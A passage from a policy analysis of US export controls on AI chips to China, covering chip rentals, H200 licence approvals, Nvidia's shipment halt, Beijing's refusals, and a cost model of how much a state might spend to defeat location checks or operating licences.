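A Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres. This would work for answering users' questions, because each request can go to a different data centre. Training a large model is harder to divide, and the rule adds together linked data centres that share a workload, so it is a bigger obstacle to training than to everyday use. The rule also depends heavily on the evidence exporters must collect about who owns a data centre's customers. A customer with concealed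 owners could go undetected, as front companies do when they buy chips.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. For comparison, 140,000 smuggled chips at $50,000 each come to $7 billion. The forecast may include sales unrelated to China, but it suggests that renting is a larger route than smuggling, and that closing the rental route would therefore matter more.

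### Chips that China may buy

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked the US Commerce Department for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and it approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent. Tencent got the 150,000 it wanted and Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports. Over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies now on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Because those firms could get chips lawfully, the Chinese state had less reason to help them evade the controls.

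Few of the approved chips arrived. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By early November, several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that roughly 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

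On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, including shipments that Washington had already approved. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the previous quarter, a figure that covers more than the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

That revenue is far too small to account for the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. It comes to $4,000 per chip, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales to China. Beijing can still get the chips just by approving the imports if Chinese buyers already own them, but not if Nvidia still controls them, because Nvidia's own halt now blocks them too.

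Chinese companies also buy weaker chips that need no such approval. In October Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200, but large numbers of them may be enough to run trained models.

### Chinese chips

The route China's leadership prefers is to use Chinese processors, which serve some purposes better than others. Officials have told companies to favour them for *inference* (running a finished model) while allowing some H200s for training. Reuters reports that Chinese chips don't yet match some of the H200's capabilities. CNAS found that by 2025 developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips.

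More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The companies could have obtained the chips through smuggling or rental. If he is right, China's leading developers still depend on American chips for training, which is where breaking the controls would help them most.

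### Why Beijing turned chips away

Chinese officials have treated suspected tracking as a reason for distrust. In December 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia, which had not yet released its location feature, denied this.

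By July 2026 Beijing was rationing Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s for training, and that approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries of the H200 even before Nvidia stopped them. Reuters attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, so fear of tracking is at most part of the explanation.

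Some Chinese scholars see American conditions on chip exports as a claim to authority over other countries' computers. In March 2026, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* argued that location checks could put servers in European and Asian research institutes within the reach of American regulators. It also argued that inspections under a draft rule Commerce had just withdrawn would turn data centres abroad into something like American enclaves. It suggested that Washington sells China limited numbers of weaker chips to keep it a follower, because a complete cutoff could speed up China's own industry. A government that believes this has one more reason to think that defeating the controls would only prolong its dependence on American chips.

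Beijing's suspicion may nevertheless lead to work on breaking controls. A government that fears a chip contains a hidden function has good reason to ask a laboratory to look for it, and a team that searches for a tracking feature learns how to defeat it. There is no public evidence of such a search in China. If one exists, it is part of the baseline effort, and its purpose could quickly change from finding these features to defeating them.

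### What the refusals show

The refusals fit poorly with the concentration view. On that view, a state treats its companies' lack of chips as its own problem, yet Beijing kept its companies waiting for hundreds of thousands of chips that had no American-mandated lock. The same officials seem unlikely to pull scientists off other work to revive 100,000 disabled H200s.

But Beijing could refuse the H200 because China had other sources of computing. Chinese companies were renting a large share of their computing abroad, ordering millions of weaker cards and buying some smuggled chips, and intermediaries were bringing in small numbers of H200s. The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Refusing it did China much less harm than going without Blackwell chips for training would. Because the H200s had no licence to defeat, Beijing never had to choose between refusing a chip and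 breaking its control.

The refusals show how Beijing ranks independence against chips while it has other sources of computing, but they are weak evidence of what it would do without them. The months after 17 February 2027 will give some indication. If Beijing starts admitting large numbers of American chips once rented computing becomes scarce, its refusals depended on having substitutes. If it still refuses, it probably values independence enough to accept a real loss, and it would have little reason to start a national programme to keep using American chips. Nvidia's halt makes the result harder to interpret, because chips may now stay out of China whatever Beijing wants.

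### What happens when the other routes close

The package that negotiators attached to the defence bill targets several of these routes. In the version that Lau and colleagues describe, the AI Overwatch Act would permanently limit sales and renting. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The Standard reported that the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking machines, which would make Chinese chips scarcer or worse. Each would raise *a*, the cost of the next best alternative.

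The effect on a state's effort can be large. Suppose an operating licence disables diverted chips, a disabled chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server, and a state wants 100,000 of them. The rental price below is invented, and the two smuggling prices are rounded from the reports above.

| Cheapest remaining alternative | Cost per chip, *a* | Worth of a break | Best outlay if *k* is $100 million | Best outlay if *k* is $1 billion |
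|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | $35,000 | $0.5 billion | $161 million (80% success) | nothing |
| Uncontrolled smuggled chips, 2024 price | $50,000 | $2 billion | $300 million (95%) | $693 million (50%) |
| Uncontrolled smuggled chips, October 2026 price | $110,000 | $8 billion | $438 million (99%) | $2.1 billion (88%) |

If a control is moderately strong, closing the other routes less than triples what a state spends on breaking it, and the state would probably have succeeded anyway. If the control is ten times as hard to break, closing those routes leads a state that would not otherwise have tried to spend twice the budget of RAND's largest category of operation. So when the other export rules work, the risk of attack rises most for a strong control. The last row is an upper limit, because 100,000 revived chips would push the price down.

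Location checks would draw more effort too, because hiding smuggling is worth more when smuggled chips sell for more. Suppose a faked location keeps investigators from stopping one in ten future shipments (an invented share). A smuggler who pays $30,000 a chip then gains an average of $2,000 a chip from the fake if chips sell at $50,000, and $8,000 if they sell at $110,000. Over 100,000 chips, with *k* at $100 million, the best amount to spend on the fake rises from $69 million to $208 million. The other measures have therefore tripled the effort to defeat the location check, even though the check itself is the same.

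This effort need not go into breaking the mechanism. A smuggler who can make more money from each chip can also afford better front companies, bribes for auditors or higher prices for chips that carry no control. As long as one of these is cheaper than a break, closing the other routes mostly leads to more ordinary smuggling. The package would provoke an attack on the mechanism only if the mechanism kept smuggled chips from working, as an operating licence or region locking would.

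### How long older chips will do instead

A supporter of the price view can reply that chips without controls will be around for years. If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026, the first location checks would become compulsory a year later. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that chips stay useful at the frontier of AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years, so one sold just before the deadline would stay useful until some time between August 2030 and late 2031. Commerce might not require anything stronger than location checks until the end of 2030. Uncontrolled chips could therefore remain useful for most of the period in which only weak controls are compulsory.

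This is a good reason not to expect a crash programme in 2027. But the older chips already running in China don't remove the need for more, because the industry there is growing. If a country's demand for computing doubled every year, the chips it holds today would meet half of it after one year and an eighth after three, even if none wore out. So only chips that buyers can still bring in are an alternative to breaking the mechanism. When data centres elsewhere replace their H100s, the old ones will come up for sale, and smugglers can bid for them.

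Location verification software could reduce this supply somewhat if the chips' owners installed it. TRT World reported that Nvidia planned to offer it on Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to support the previous two generations.

Older chips therefore delay the point at which a state would most want to break the mechanism, perhaps until around 2030. By then, today's uncontrolled chips will have fallen well behind, Commerce may be requiring something stronger, and China's own chips will have had several more years to improve. If China's chips can train leading models by then, closing the remaining routes around the controls may provoke very little effort to break them. Otherwise, a state that had gone round the controls for years would have few ways left to get the computing power it wanted other than breaking the mechanism.
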